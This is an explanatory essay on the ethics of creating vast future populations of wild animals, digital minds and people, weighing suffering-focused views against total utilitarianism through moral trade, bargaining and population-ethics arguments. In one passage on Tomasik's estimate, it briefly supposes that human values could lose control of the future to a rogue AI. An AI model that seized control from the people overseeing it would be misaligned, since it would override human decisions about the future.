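# Creating new sentient populations in the long-term future: the disputes that compromise leaves open

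## What the two sides can agree on, and what remains

Humans, or whatever succeeds them, may one day be able to create new populations of sentient beings on an unprecedented scale. A sentient being can feel, so its life can go well or badly for it. These populations could include wild animals on planets that humans have seeded with life, minds that run on computers, and many more ordinary people. Moral philosophers and a loose community of writers on the distant future disagree about whether anyone should create them. Some want above all to prevent suffering, while others want the future to hold far more happiness, life, knowledge or diversity. People with opposed values can often strike bargains that both sides prefer to a fight, which narrows the practical conflict but does not resolve all of it.

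### Two families of values

A suffering-focused view is any view that gives preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness or other goods. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) uses the phrase as an umbrella term and describes most of the views under it as pluralistic, meaning that they treat other things as morally important too. Knutsson and Vinding, who both hold such views, write in their introduction to the subject that no sharp line separates these views from the rest of ethics. Strong negative utilitarianism, at one end of the range, holds that the only aim is to minimise suffering. Weaker versions allow that happiness has positive value but hold that reducing suffering generally comes first, and some add duties and rights, such as respect for autonomy. The main worry is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort.

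A lot depends on the exchange rate, meaning how much happiness a given view requires to make up for one unit of suffering. Someone with a rate of ten to one will welcome many futures that someone with a rate of a million to one would want to prevent. A strong negative utilitarian holds that no amount of happiness is enough.

Growth-oriented views hold that a future with more of some good is better, so expansion is worth pursuing. They differ about what the good is. Welfarists count only how lives go for those who live them, and a welfarist who favours growth (such as a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing) wants more happy lives. Non-welfarists also value such things as life, beauty or knowledge for their own sake. Marshall Savage, in a 1994 book on colonising the galaxy, wrote that to turn away from spreading life would be "a crime of unutterable magnitude". Tomasik (2011)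 opens *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* with Savage's words to illustrate the opposing view. Tomasik is a suffering-focused writer and would strongly dislike Savage's project.

### Three disputes

One remaining dispute is whether to spread wild ecosystems to other worlds. People could do this by terraforming, which means changing a planet so that Earth's organisms can live on it, or by directed panspermia, which means deliberately sending organisms, usually microbes, to seed lifeless worlds. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, think that advances in space technology and biotechnology could soon let humans attempt directed panspermia, and perhaps succeed. They add that biocentric theories, on which living things matter whether or not they can feel, support the attempt. Suffering-focused critics worry about what would evolve or live there. Predation, disease and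 early death are widespread in the ecosystems we know, and Tomasik, in an unfinished paper, asks whether future humans should create more such ecosystems at all or pause to look for more compassionate alternatives.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, assumed for the argument to be capable of sentience. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025, from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle, 65% that someone will create one by 2100, and 20% that someone will do so by 2030. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample may lean towards people who already find digital minds likely or important, so these figures are weak evidence. The respondents disagreed about whether the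 minds' welfare would be positive or negative overall.

If digital minds are possible, there could be very many of them. Life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of the energy its star gives off, and Tomasik points out that a civilisation able to harness more of that energy could run orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does now. He lists several ways some of that computation might produce suffering, even if nobody wants it to. Scientists might simulate evolution, including wild animals, and planners might simulate wars in detail to see who would win. Useful learning algorithms might contain what he calls suffering subroutines, component processes similar enough to pain in a brain that they really hurt. The dispute is over whether to create a vast and mostly happy digital population when a fraction of it will suffer.

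The two sides also disagree about how fast to expand. The Milky Way has perhaps 100 to 400 billion stars, and the Virgo Supercluster, the larger group of galaxies to which it belongs, has about 200 trillion. Growth-oriented people see these stars as unused resources, some of which are lost with each delay. Suffering-focused people take the scale as a reason to expand slowly or not at all, since any mistake in the first wave of settlement could be repeated around every star it reaches.

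### What both sides would sign

Almost nobody in the growth-oriented camp values suffering as such, so both camps would accept some measures that prevent much suffering while slowing growth only slightly. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a robotics company that trains its machines with a very effective algorithm that also causes them conscious pain. Campaigners want a ban, but after a long fight in the legislature, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only where it shows an ethics committee a clear need. This prevents most of the suffering and lets the company keep the uses it cares about most.

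His proposal for space has the same form. Suffering reducers would stop trying to block settlement, which he thinks they have little chance of doing anyway, and settlers would give more weight to preventing suffering as they expand.

Such arrangements are examples of what Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, calls moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his leading example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about farm animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. Neither changes the other's mind, but Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to poverty charities if Paul stops eating meat. Paul would not give up meat for the animals' sake, but it is a small sacrifice for him, and in return several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he believes in. Victoria already gave about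 $100 a year to such charities and would not have given 1% for their sake alone, but the trade lets her roughly double her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum.

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each side can expect if they reach no agreement. Here, Paul would keep eating meat and Victoria would keep giving her $100. The gains from trade are how much better off the deal makes each side than it would be at the disagreement point. A party who expects less from a deal than from the disagreement point will refuse it.

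### From 50 to 60

Tomasik applies the idea to an imagined contest over the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce wild suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. The two groups are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human or greater abilities, and the winner will be able to impose its values on everything within reach. They are equally matched, so each has a 50% chance of winning.

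If total victory is worth 100 to the winner, defeat is worth 0, and each side has an even chance of winning, then fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 to each side. The disagreement point is therefore (50, 50).

Now suppose the two sides negotiate. The ecologists may care more about the diversity of species than about the number of organisms, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites. Some might accept lifelike robots, or simulated wildlife with the suffering parts of the computation removed. So the welfarists propose to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the large animals do not depend on. They would keep some of every species and supply robots and painless simulations. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side then gets 60 for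 certain instead of an expected 50.

The extra 10 points come from the choice of which animals to remove. The welfarists remove 60% of what they wanted to remove, but with the substitutes in place, the ecologists lose only 40 points out of 100. Certainty adds nothing, because on this scale a sure 50 is worth the same as an even chance of 100.

Tomasik also draws the possible deals as a curve, using the illustrative formula *E* = 100 − *W*²/100, where *W* is the value to the welfarists and *E* the value to the ecologists. Starting from a complete ecologist victory, the ecologists lose 1 point when the welfarists gain their first 10, but 19 points when the welfarists gain their last 10. The two values are equal at about 62 each, close to the 60 in the story. If the curve were a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 0), each point gained by one side would be a point lost by the other, and the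 best equal split would be 50 each, no better than fighting.

If the two sides have unequal power, the disagreement point moves, for example to 80 and 20, and the deal moves with it. Exactly how the parties should divide the surplus is a question for formal bargaining theory, but the surplus is limited. Once the two sides are on the curve, any further change that helps one side hurts the other. At the equal split, the welfarists could gain another 10 points only if the ecologists lost about 13, so the ecologists have no reason to agree.

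Some pairs of values offer no surplus from compromise. In Tomasik's toy case, one agent wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and neither values the other's product. If each agent values every extra unit as much as the last, both are indifferent between dividing the resources in proportion to their power and gambling for all of them. For some other agents, compromise is worse than a gamble. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A brain made from half the available matter *M* is then worth (*M*/2)² = *M*²/4, while an even chance of using all of it has an expected value of *M*²/2. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

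### Three tests for an irreducible dispute

An irreducible dispute is a conflict that remains even when both sides agree on the facts and have adopted safeguards that demand little of either side, because on that issue one side's gain is the other's loss. Three tests are needed to establish that a dispute is irreducible, though people are quick to assume that theirs is. To try the tests, suppose that the ecologists and welfarists have settled the termite question in their deal and are now arguing about the wolves and the deer.

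*The dispute must persist after both sides agree on the facts.* Much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts, according to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that works on the long-term future. Two people may differ over legal euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences for society. The disputes about new populations also have a large factual part. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* separates two variables that determine whether seeding other planets would be desirable, one empirical and the other about which theory of value is correct. Tomasik's opposition to space settlement is also partly factual, since he puts the probability that settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%, leaving compromises aside. If it turned out not to, he and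 supporters of settlement would have little to disagree about. The dispute over wolves and deer is different because both sides may agree entirely on how much a deer suffers when wolves kill it and still disagree about whether there should be wolves.

*There may be no hybrid outcome that satisfies both sides.* A hybrid is a single use of resources that both sides consider good. Forethought gives the example of people who value only bliss and people who chiefly value wisdom, who could together create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Similar-looking values can be harder to combine than distant ones. Two believers who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. In the case of the wolves, the obvious hybrid is robot wolves. These would satisfy some ecologists but not the philosopher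 Daniel Dennett, who wrote that he was glad to know there were predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties". Tomasik adds that the robots might well suffer a little too.

Dividing the territory can substitute for a hybrid, but only when neither side much minds what the other does with its share. Forethought describes such a settlement, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, total utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies, and each group ends up with something close to its ideal. Division doesn't work with a suffering-focused party, which may want few galaxies for itself but cares a great deal about what happens in everyone else's.

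*The two sides may have no easy concessions left.* Forethought asks the reader to imagine two moral views, each with its own list of improvements to the world in order of priority. The items near the top are the same, such as curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Further down, the shared items run out, and pursuing a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future on the other. A dispute is not yet irreducible, however bitter, as long as a slightly slower algorithm would spare a million minds, or a settler would gladly give up a planet that a suffering reducer wants left empty. The ecologists and welfarists have already exhausted concessions like these, and they still disagree because the hunt is part of what the ecologists want to keep and suffering is part of the hunt.

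So the dispute over the wolves passes all three tests, at least for ecologists like Dennett. It fails the test of hybrids for people who would accept the robots, and a further deal is open to them. Whether a dispute is irreducible can therefore depend on who is having it, even when the slogans are the same.

### Deals across several issues

An irreducible dispute on one issue can still be part of a bargain that covers others. Ord illustrates this with two colleagues. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that fights gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that promotes it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will roughly cancel and that both colleagues think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 there instead. They still disagree about guns as much as before, but the bargain only requires *some* area in which their views are not diametrically opposed.

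The three disputes about new populations could be handled the same way. A total utilitarian who wants trillions of happy digital minds may not care much about wild ecosystems, and could promise never to seed a planet with life if the other side stops resisting the pace of expansion. Tomasik has something like this in mind when he says that, even if settlement goes ahead, suffering reducers will want a say in whether it spreads wildlife or runs painful simulations. The trade depends on the two sides ranking the issues differently. A biocentrist would reject it, because creating living worlds is their whole reason for settling space.

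A package also requires what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. Ord thinks this trust is hard to secure, because contracts cannot enforce it and people are often unsure what they themselves would have done. Suffering reducers who offer to stop resisting expansion face a similar problem. If the settlers doubt that the resistance would ever have amounted to much, they will not concede much to end it.

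Compromise is also difficult over values that people hold sacred. Tomasik notes that offering people money for a concession on such a value tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they may concede in return for something else they hold sacred. A biocentrist who regards seeding dead worlds as a duty could well react the same way to an offer of a few extra galaxies.

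## The case against creating them: suffering-focused views

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks readers to imagine a future population of 10³² people, 99.999999% of whom live extremely happy lives. The other 10²⁴, more than a hundred trillion times the number of people alive today, live lives full of extreme suffering. Vinding thinks the happy lives cannot justify creating the miserable ones.

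People who agree with Vinding do so for different reasons, which are easy to confuse. Some hold that suffering weighs more than happiness, others that the absence of happiness harms no one who does not exist, and others that one being's joy cannot compensate for another's agony. A more practical worry is that the worst suffering takes few resources to produce and is hard to rule out once there are enough minds. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Which ones they accept determines whether they must oppose creating the population Vinding describes or only insist on care in creating it.

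### Suffering weighs more than happiness

Vinding asks how much of the worst possible suffering someone would endure for ten years of the greatest possible happiness, if they could have a calm, neutral state instead. He expects many people to refuse any such trade, and the most willing to accept no more than about a day of suffering, a ratio of 1 to 3,650. The figure is his guess about other people, but he also cites a review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who found that bad events, emotions and feedback affect people more strongly than good ones, with hardly any exceptions.

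This evidence is about how intense suffering can get compared with happiness. A classical utilitarian, who gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, can accept all of it. The claim that suffering matters more than equally intense happiness is a separate, moral one. Either claim, that suffering can be more intense or that it matters more, would raise the exchange rate, meaning that it would take more happiness to outweigh suffering.

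A high exchange rate between happiness and suffering is still not enough to justify opposing Vinding's population, which has about a hundred million happy lives for every miserable one. If the lives are equally long and intense, then at 3,650 to one the happiness outweighs the suffering about 27,000 times over. Vinding himself points out that when a population is large enough, even a very demanding rate permits more torment than Earth could physically hold. Anyone who objects only by giving suffering more weight needs a rate above a hundred million to one, and even that would be too low for a slightly happier population. People with a more ordinary rate have good reason to pay for safeguards and to avoid populations whose mix of happy and miserable lives they cannot predict, but no reason to oppose this one.

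### Nobody misses the joy they never had

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". David Benatar, another philosopher, makes the idea more exact. As Vinding sets it out, Benatar argues that pain is bad and pleasure is good, and that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. On this view, a being who is never created avoids all pain and loses nothing.

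Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino, in their case for suffering-focused views for the Center on Long-Term Risk, test the intuition by imagining a traveller who has time to reach only one of two planets. The traveller could bring a million happy beings into existence on the first planet, which is empty, or help 1,000 miserable beings on the second to live happily. Many people would choose the second, although the first offers a thousand times as many happy lives.

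This shows that many people give priority to beings who already exist and need help, but they may still value the million happy lives, since someone with time for both trips might gladly make both. Gloor and Mannino partly answer this objection by noting that most people think preventing a million new miserable lives is at least as important as protecting the happiness of 1,000 existing beings. So a preference for those who already exist cannot be the whole explanation, because it seems to apply to happiness and not to misery.

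If the strong form of the claim is right, it is enough to justify opposing the creation of Vinding's population, even without giving suffering any special weight. The 10³² happy lives would add nothing to the balance, and the 10²⁴ terrible lives would still count against it. The milder claim that nobody has a duty to create happy people is not enough, because it leaves open whether their happiness, once they exist, can compensate for the terrible lives.

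One difficulty for the strong form is that if a new life's joys count for nothing, a single headache makes the life bad to create. Benatar accepts something close to this and holds that coming into existence is always a harm. Others avoid this conclusion by letting each life's joys offset its own pains, so that only lives that are bad overall count against creation. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay acknowledges another difficulty in a footnote. On some views of this kind, adding a very happy child and adding a fairly happy child are both neutral, so these views seem to give no reason to prefer adding the happier one.

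### One being's joy and another's agony

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question* uses a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to ask whether the number of people who benefit from someone's suffering matters. A technician is trapped in agony in a transmitter room during the World Cup. Stopping the broadcast would free him and give millions of viewers a less exciting evening, but none of them would suffer. Many people think the number of viewers does not matter. Derek Parfit called a related principle "clearly true": benefits to one person who is already well off cannot compensate for another's burdens, although he made an exception for people one loves.

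In such cases, readers may be reacting to the way somebody treats the victim. Vinding tries to remove this confound by comparing two versions of a case. In the first, an onlooker can press a button that makes A torture B, which gives C, who knows nothing about it, an even greater amount of pleasure. In the second, the torture instead spares C even worse torture. A treats B the same way in both, yet Vinding finds that only the second could be permissible, however great C's pleasure in the first. This is decent evidence that most people would not accept agony in exchange for an equal amount of pleasure, but weaker evidence that no amount of pleasure would ever be enough, since nobody has reliable intuitions about amounts like 10³².

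In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) gives an argument that depends less on such cases. He does not endorse its conclusion, but he shows how hard it is to avoid. Here, a *lousy* life is one that is only just not worth living. The argument has two main premises.

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- Whatever good lives someone adds to the world, adding enough lousy lives alongside them makes the result worse than adding nobody.

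Mogensen also assumes that people can rank any two populations, that "better than" is transitive, and that the ranking does not depend on lives that are the same in both. It follows that *one* tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of lousy lives. Replacing ten billion tortured lives one at a time, each with *k* lousy lives, would then show that the ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten billion × *k* lousy lives, which contradicts the first premise.

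Now let *X* be the existing population, *G* any number of good lives, *L* a lousy life and *T* a tortured one, and read ≻ as "is better than". By the second premise there is some number *n* for which

*X* ≻ *X* + *G* + *nL*.

Since *n* lousy lives are better than one tortured life,

*X* + *G* + *nL* ≻ *X* + *G* + *T*.

Therefore *X* ≻ *X* + *G* + *T*. Adding one tortured life makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives come with it or how good they are.

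Someone who wants to create Vinding's population has to reject part of this argument. Denying that people can rank every pair of populations does not help much, because a weaker conclusion survives, that some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. If that number is ten billion, Vinding's population exceeds it a hundred trillion times over. Rejecting the first premise usually means accepting that a vast number of lousy lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. Rejecting the second means accepting that some lives are so good that one may add any number of lousy ones for their sake.

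The argument does not trouble committed total utilitarians, who already reject the first premise. It is a bigger problem for people who find both premises obvious and also want a vast, mostly happy future. If they keep both premises, they have to oppose any population they expect to include a tortured life, whatever the population's exchange rate or size.

### Omelas in space

Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, locked in a dark room. Everyone knows about the child, and most people come to accept it, but a few leave. In his 2013 essay *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik argues that anyone who thinks the city should not exist ought to reconsider their support for settling space.

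He describes several reactions to the story. A reader may at first be appalled and then decide, as he did in 2006, that this reaction fails to appreciate how much joy there is in the rest of the city. Another may object that the arrangement is unfair, but would accept it if everyone suffered a little for their own greater joy. A third may think that no paradise can outweigh such misery, which is closer to his present view. He thinks space settlement should worry all of them, including those who accept Omelas, because it would probably contain far more suffering per unit of happiness than the city does, and might contain more suffering than happiness.

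Supporters of settlement can reply that the happiness of Omelas depends on the child's suffering, whereas suffering in a galactic civilisation would be accidental and perhaps avoidable. Tomasik answers that the citizens of Omelas do not want the child to suffer either, but cannot have their paradise without it. He thinks that settlers, similarly, cannot have theirs without a risk of enormous suffering that no precaution will remove.

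Mogensen gives a reason to doubt that the reaction to Omelas carries over to settlement. He thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child by using it for everyone else's benefit. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and suffers for unrelated reasons, but that rescuing it would destroy Omelas. In this case, he no longer feels that the city must be sacrificed. Settlers who do not need anyone to suffer look more like this second Omelas. Tomasik would not consider the difference very important. He asks why someone who would not personally torture a being to bring happy people into existence would set up natural and social forces to do it for them.

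The comparison therefore depends on how likely the suffering is and whether knowingly allowing a harm is about as bad as inflicting it.

### How Tomasik reaches 70%

Tomasik estimates a 70% chance that settling space would increase suffering. He goes through the ways settlers might reduce suffering and asks whether something similar would increase it, without using a formula to reach the estimate.

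Tomasik would expect space settlement to increase total suffering even if every reachable planet held suffering wild animals and the settlers were determined to help them. Starlight could power so much computation that suffering would have to be exceedingly rare in it for the total to fall. Rescue is also uncertain, since nobody has found such animals, alien life may mostly resemble bacteria or plants, and environmentalists might want everyone to leave it alone. Spreading Earth's life would spread creatures already known to be sentient, and small capsules that can start life are easier to send out than rescue missions. Even if settlers persuaded aliens to run kinder simulations, the settlers would run their own, probably of minds like theirs, which are more likely to be sentient than the minds aliens would simulate.

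A main reason for his remaining doubt is that aliens might settle the same region if humans do not. Suppose that settlement by aliens would score −1 and settlement guided by human values −0.5. Suppose also that there is an even chance that human values lose control, perhaps to a rogue AI, with results as bad as the aliens'. The expected score of settlement from Earth is then

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75.

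If humans don't settle space, the expected score is −*P*, where *P* is the probability that aliens settle it instead. Human settlement is better only if *P* is above 75%, which Tomasik thinks is hard to defend. He chose the inputs for illustration, and the answer would change if aliens were much crueller or much kinder than humans.

The 70% figure doesn't account for compromise or for happiness, which Tomasik grants settlement would plausibly increase. It also covers only the probability that suffering rises, not the size of the increase. A total utilitarian could put that probability at 99% and still favour settlement if they expected happiness to rise by more than suffering.

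The claim that terrible suffering is hard to rule out supports caution by itself, and it supports opposition when combined with the belief that joy cannot compensate for another's agony. Someone who holds that belief might not object to a population guaranteed to be free of agony, but if Tomasik is right, nobody will be able to guarantee that for a population of 10³².

### Trading pain for joy within one life

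People often accept pain for the sake of pleasure, so it may seem odd to deny that joy can compensate for suffering. The usual reply is that they make this trade within their own lives. Someone who decides to cross painfully hot sand for a swim is the same person who feels the burn and enjoys the water.

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay changes the case to a computer that can create isolated experiences. An operator could devote 10% of it to moments of walking on hot sand and 90% to moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less clear in this case that running both would be "worth it", or even what that would mean. The essay suggests that people cross the sand partly out of craving, or a taste for adventure and novelty, and that these reasons no longer apply when the moments are separate.

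This shows that accepting a trade within one life does not automatically justify a trade between lives. But the case also leaves out much of what growth-oriented people want to create. Digital people could have memories, projects and friendships, so the happy ones would not be just a collection of swimming moments. The case is a stronger objection to simulating disconnected experiences than to creating whole lives.

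The essay also asks whether the reader would rather die painlessly now or endure a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. It concedes that some people would choose the torture. But almost anyone would want to withdraw their consent during that week, and might be glad of the choice a few years later, so there is no neutral moment from which to judge. Vinding cites the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's principle that one may harm people without their consent to save them from greater harm, but not to give them a pure benefit. Since nobody can consent to being created, a total utilitarian who wants to create 10²⁴ miserable lives for the sake of others cannot appeal to bargains that people choose for themselves.

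### The empty universe

The most common objection to these views is that anyone who holds them must prefer an empty universe to a flourishing one. Mogensen considers the apparent support for extinction the greatest drawback of his conclusion. If even one tortured life outweighs every good life to come, and the future will almost certainly contain tortured lives, it seems better that nobody else ever exists.

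Many of the replies concern killing. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, whose views Vinding describes, thinks that no amount of bliss justifies allowing one being's lifelong torture, but is sure that destroying sentient life would be wrong, even if done painlessly. He combines a strong duty to reduce suffering with respect for persons and their autonomy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's “The weight of suffering”* similarly argues that Mogensen's conclusion about value ranks tortured lives against good ones but leaves open how bad murder or violated rights may be. Vinding adds that any attempt to end life would probably backfire by making the future less cooperative and less compassionate.

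These are good replies to the charge that suffering reducers should destroy the world, but they do not help much with the creation of new populations, since leaving a galaxy empty kills nobody. Many holders of suffering-focused views accept that their views favor leaving it empty and deny that this counts against them. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, describe empty space as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful". The Center for Reducing Suffering observes that people are horrified by suffering on Earth, while almost nobody mourns the lack of happiness on Mars.

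The Mars example has some force, but people are also bad at caring about things they have never imagined. Popular opinion does not settle the matter. Vinding cites a Future of Life Institute survey of more than 14,000 people, who chose minimising suffering as the ideal aim of a future civilisation more often than any other goal, but someone could choose that goal and still be dismayed by an empty galaxy.

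Suffering-focused people also disagree about whether a flourishing galaxy with no extreme suffering could be better than an empty one. Vinding allows that it could, depending on what else has value. On the stricter view that he and Knutsson find plausible, nothing has positive value for its own sake, and a life can at best be free of flaws. They doubt that real lives often, if ever, reach that standard. So on that view even a very happy galaxy would seem slightly worse than an empty one, unless its people prevented suffering elsewhere.

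## The case for creating them: more happy lives

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of the welfare in it. If *w*ᵢ is how well the life of being *i* goes for it, positive when the life is worth living and negative when it is worse than nothing, the value of an outcome is

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

Total utilitarians hold that two beings with the same welfare count for twice as much as one, wherever and whenever they live. Knutsson and Vinding see nothing wrong with an empty galaxy, but to a total utilitarian it has zero value when it could have held billions of good lives.

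The basic argument is that good and bad lives should count in the same way. Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad to create a child who will know only misery, and that this is because the life would be bad for the child. A happy life would be good for the child in the same sense, and it is hard to explain why that good should count for nothing.

The total view implies that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some far larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion, and it is a well-known objection to the view. In a harsher version, the larger population also includes many people in agony, and the total view still implies that it would be better if it had enough barely happy lives.

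Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, does not think the repugnant conclusion is a reason to reject the total view. He doubts that anyone's intuitions about such cases are trustworthy, and he points to proofs that every theory of population violates some compelling intuition. The average view, for example, which ranks outcomes by welfare per head, can imply that adding a few people with miserable lives is better than adding many people whose lives are good but below average. The proofs don't favour the total view, but they mean that its critics must defend awkward implications too.

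### Is a happy life neutral?

Many people share Narveson's view that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality, and he shares it. Elsewhere, Broome imagines a couple who would neither gain nor lose by having a child and decide against it for some unimportant reason. Few of us think the couple has done anything wrong, even if the child would almost certainly have had a good life. The intuition also affects policy. When economists estimate the value of safer roads, they count the people whose lives the roads save and ignore the descendants those people go on to have.

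Broome reports an argument for neutrality from Narveson: one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, and existing is not better for a person than never existing. But the first premise is too strict. Gottlieb compares ten people with severe nausea to ten different people, only five of whom have it. The first outcome is surely worse, although nobody in it would have been better off in the second.

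Broome's own argument against neutrality compares three outcomes. Here it is with a person called Ann:

- *A*: Ann never exists.
- *B*: Ann exists and has welfare 5.
- *C*: Ann exists and has welfare 9.

Everyone else is equally well off in *A*, *B* and *C*. Suppose adding Ann at either level is neutral, in the sense that the world is equally good with or without her. Then *B* is as good as *A*, and *A* is as good as *C*, so *B* is as good as *C*. But *C* is better for Ann and no worse for anyone else, so *C* is better than *B*. At most one level of welfare can therefore be neutral in this sense. Adding a life above that level makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse.

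On the total view, adding a person makes the world better if their wellbeing is above zero. If the threshold were 7 instead, adding Ann at 5 would make the world worse even though her life is good for her. Rabinowicz (2009) finds that kind of result rather implausible in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, although he is defending neutrality against Broome.

His defence is that "neutral" should not mean "equally good". A world with Ann and a world without her may be incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Then *A* can be incommensurate with both *B* and *C* without contradiction, even though *C* is better than *B*. Similarly, a career in law may be neither better nor worse for someone than a career in music, and a small rise in lawyers' pay need not make law the better choice. Broome objects that such cases usually involve a clash between values,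 and that adding one person involves no obvious clash. Rabinowicz answers that one person can permissibly prefer the world with Ann while another permissibly prefers the world without her. Qizilbash (2007) defends a related account.

Broome's most serious objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Rabinowicz sets it out with four outcomes, in which 1 and 3 are both neutral levels:

| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Cain |
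|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| *Q* | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| *R* | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *S* | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

*R* is better than *Q*, because Cain gains more than Eve loses. If *P* were better than *R*, it would therefore also be better than *Q*, but *Q* differs from *P* only by a neutral addition. If *R* were better than *P*, it would also be better than *S*, because *P* is better than *S*, but *R* differs from *S* only by a neutral addition. So *P* and *R* must be incommensurate. But moving from *P* to *R* harms Eve and adds a supposedly neutral life, and one would expect a harm plus something neutral to be a harm. Rabinowicz accepts the result and denies that it is a fault.

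Anyone who opposes Vinding's population because its happy lives count for nothing faces a problem. Suppose that levels 1 and 9 are both neutral, and that there are three possible outcomes. In the first, nobody new exists. In the second, 10³² new people exist at level 1. In the third, the same people exist, all at level 9 except for 10²⁴ who are in agony. Someone who lets large gains to some people outweigh losses to others will judge the third outcome better than the second. Because level 1 is neutral, the first is not better than the second, so it can't be better than the third. To keep opposing the third, they have to deny that the gains outweigh the agony, which is the separate claim that one being's joy cannot compensate for another's agony.

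### Why a few stars are not enough

If each star can support *k* people with average welfare *w*, then *N* stars can support a total welfare of *N* × *k* × *w*. The total view is therefore linear in resources, meaning that twice as many stars are worth twice as much. A total utilitarian who gets 1% of the reachable stars gets about 1% of what they want. The average view is different, because adding a second galaxy of equally happy people wouldn't change the average.

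The relationship need not be exactly linear, since some stars are easier to use than others. It also doesn't hold for someone who thinks each further happy life matters less than the one before, and growth for the sake of life or knowledge may level off too. But a fixed discount on new lives would not change much. Gottlieb cites a calculation that assumes a 1% chance of civilisation lasting another billion years on Earth, with ten billion people in each century. The expected number of future people is then 10¹⁵, even without settling other planets. If a new happy life counted only a thousandth as much as an existing one, those people would still count as much as 10¹² existing people.

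This is also why total utilitarians give so much weight to Nick Bostrom's estimates of the lives lost by delaying space settlement. For the same reason, they care whether Carl Shulman is right that settlers who want to create value would be only slightly slower than rivals who just want to expand.

### Would the future be good?

Even a total utilitarian should oppose expansion if it would create more misery than happiness. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) think it probably would not. They adopt the total view for much of their argument and assume that nearly all the welfare at stake lies in futures where humans or their successors settle space.

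Extrapolating from the present gives no clear answer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a future in which humans and animals spread through space much as they are today. Total welfare is positive if each being's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. With the square root, an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth. Since there are at least a hundred million insects and spiders for every person, their welfare then dominates the total.

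Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that powerful successors who deliberately create minds to feel a certain way would probably create bliss far more often than agony. Very few people want others to suffer for its own sake, and many want others to be happy. Such minds could also contain much more welfare per unit of resources than minds built for work, so the intended happiness might outweigh the accidental suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settlement has positive expected value on most welfarist views, though not on strongly suffering-focused ones.

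Accidental suffering is hard to estimate. The essay assumes that successors would affect the minds they use as tools at random, with no tendency to make their lives better or worse. A commenter replied that humans are indifferent to chickens, and that breeding and confinement have probably made chickens' lives worse than those of their wild ancestors. Digital workers' lives could also get worse as their owners demanded more of them. Brauner answered that their lives might still be good overall and that we know very little about how anyone would make or use such minds. He added that he had never given this part of the argument much weight.

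Suffering-focused critics also argue that successors could share our considered values and still accept a great deal of agony in order to grow. A civilisation that spreads across galaxies probably values spreading. Factory farming grew enormously in the twentieth century, although hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer.

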